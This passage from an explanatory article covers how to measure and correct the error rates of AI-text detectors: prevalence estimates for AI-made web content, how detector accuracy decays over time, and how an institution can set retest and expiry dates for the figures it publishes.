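The website can use the last column to check whether the TPR has fallen. It can draw 100 unflagged submissions at random and ask the writers for drafts or notes. About three should turn out to be AI-made if the TPR is still 90%, but about 16 if it has fallen to 60%. Some writers will refuse or lie, so the real difference will be less clear, but a sample this small can still reveal a large decline.

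In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026.

To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI-made text was online. They had set the threshold of their main detector, an open version of Pangram, for a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. It flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Website templates seem to have triggered many of these flags. To check that the flags were wrong, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version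 had flagged.

Pages from before 2022 can't be used to measure TPR, so Visokay and colleagues took it from benchmarks. On English text, it ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the benchmark. At an FPR of 4.5%, the estimated amount of AI-made text is about 1.55 times as high with a TPR of 66% as with a TPR of 100%. They left out a benchmark that the developers had used to train the detector. Including it would have raised the estimated TPR from 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated amount of AI-made text by about a fifth.

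Their statistical model allows the error rates to shift once, after 2021. But a lower TPR and less AI-made text have the same effect on the share of flagged pages, so the estimated shift in the TPR depends largely on an assumption the researchers chose beforehand. The reported range of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrow partly because of this assumption. If newer generators have lowered the TPR further since 2022, the true share of AI-made text is higher and has probably grown faster recently than the 8.1 points a year that Visokay and colleagues estimate.

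The correction can also show that an assumed error rate is wrong. If a detector flags 1% of items and its FPR is assumed to be 2%, the formula gives a true share of about −1%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* notes that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. If the detector does better than guessing, its FPR on the current material can be at most 1%, because it flags AI-made items at a higher rate than human-made ones, so its overall flag rate can't be lower than its FPR.

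A detector's uncertainty can be another warning sign. Biswas measured how close to 0.5 a detector's scores were on batches of images, each from one generator. With an AUC of 0.99, this measure identified the generators on which the detector's probabilities were unreliable, and it needs no labels. In practice, though, uploads aren't sorted by generator, and the measure gives no warning when a detector is confidently wrong. For example, one detector in NIST's 2024 pilot gave a whole set of AI-made summaries the lowest possible score.

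### Setting a retest date and an expiry date

An expiry date is the day after which nobody should quote a figure without a new test. To set one, an institution first decides how poor a detector it can tolerate. The university in the earlier example had a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 5%, so 17% of its flags were wrong. If it can accept a quarter of its flags being wrong and the FPR stays at 1%, the TPR must stay above 57%. The detector's margin over chance (TPR minus FPR) can then fall from 89 points to 56.

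With a half-life of *H* years, a margin falls from *M* to a lower limit *L* in

*H* × log₂(*M* ÷ *L*) years.

Here log₂(89 ÷ 56) is 0.67. At RINE's half-life of one year, the figure expires after eight months. At Gemma 3's 3.4 years, it lasts about two years and three months. Both half-lives come from tests on images, so they are only placeholders for a text detector. An institution that has no frozen curve for its own detector should use the shorter half-life until two or three rounds of testing give it a better estimate. Retesting has to start early enough for the new results to be ready before the old ones expire. If a full test takes two months, the university should start it after six months.

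The formula assumes a steady decline, but Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors collapsed on 2 of 20 new versions and did well on the others. If each release has a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and companies release four models that students use in six months, the chance of at least one collapse before the scheduled retest is 34%. Some events should therefore trigger a check immediately:

- A company releases a new version of a generator that the people being checked are likely to use.
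- The maker updates the detector, or scores on the anchor set change.
- The share of flagged items changes sharply without an obvious reason.
- The institution starts to check a new kind of document or a new group of people.

After a new generator is released, the tester can run a small check by making 50 items with it and running the full test if the detector flags fewer than 40. If the TPR is still 90%, the check triggers the full test about 1% of the time. If the TPR has dropped to 60%, the check misses the drop about 0.2% of the time. It misses a drop to 75% about a quarter of the time, so it does not replace the scheduled retest. The tester also has to measure the FPR again after an update to the detector.

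The university could then publish its figure as "TPR 90%, FPR 1%, version 4.1, tested on 2 November 2026 with generators released up to September 2026. Retest starts by 1 May 2027. Expires on 1 July 2027, or earlier if the detector changes or fails a check on a new generator." After it expires, the figure remains useful for essays from autumn 2026 if the university scores them with version 4.1.
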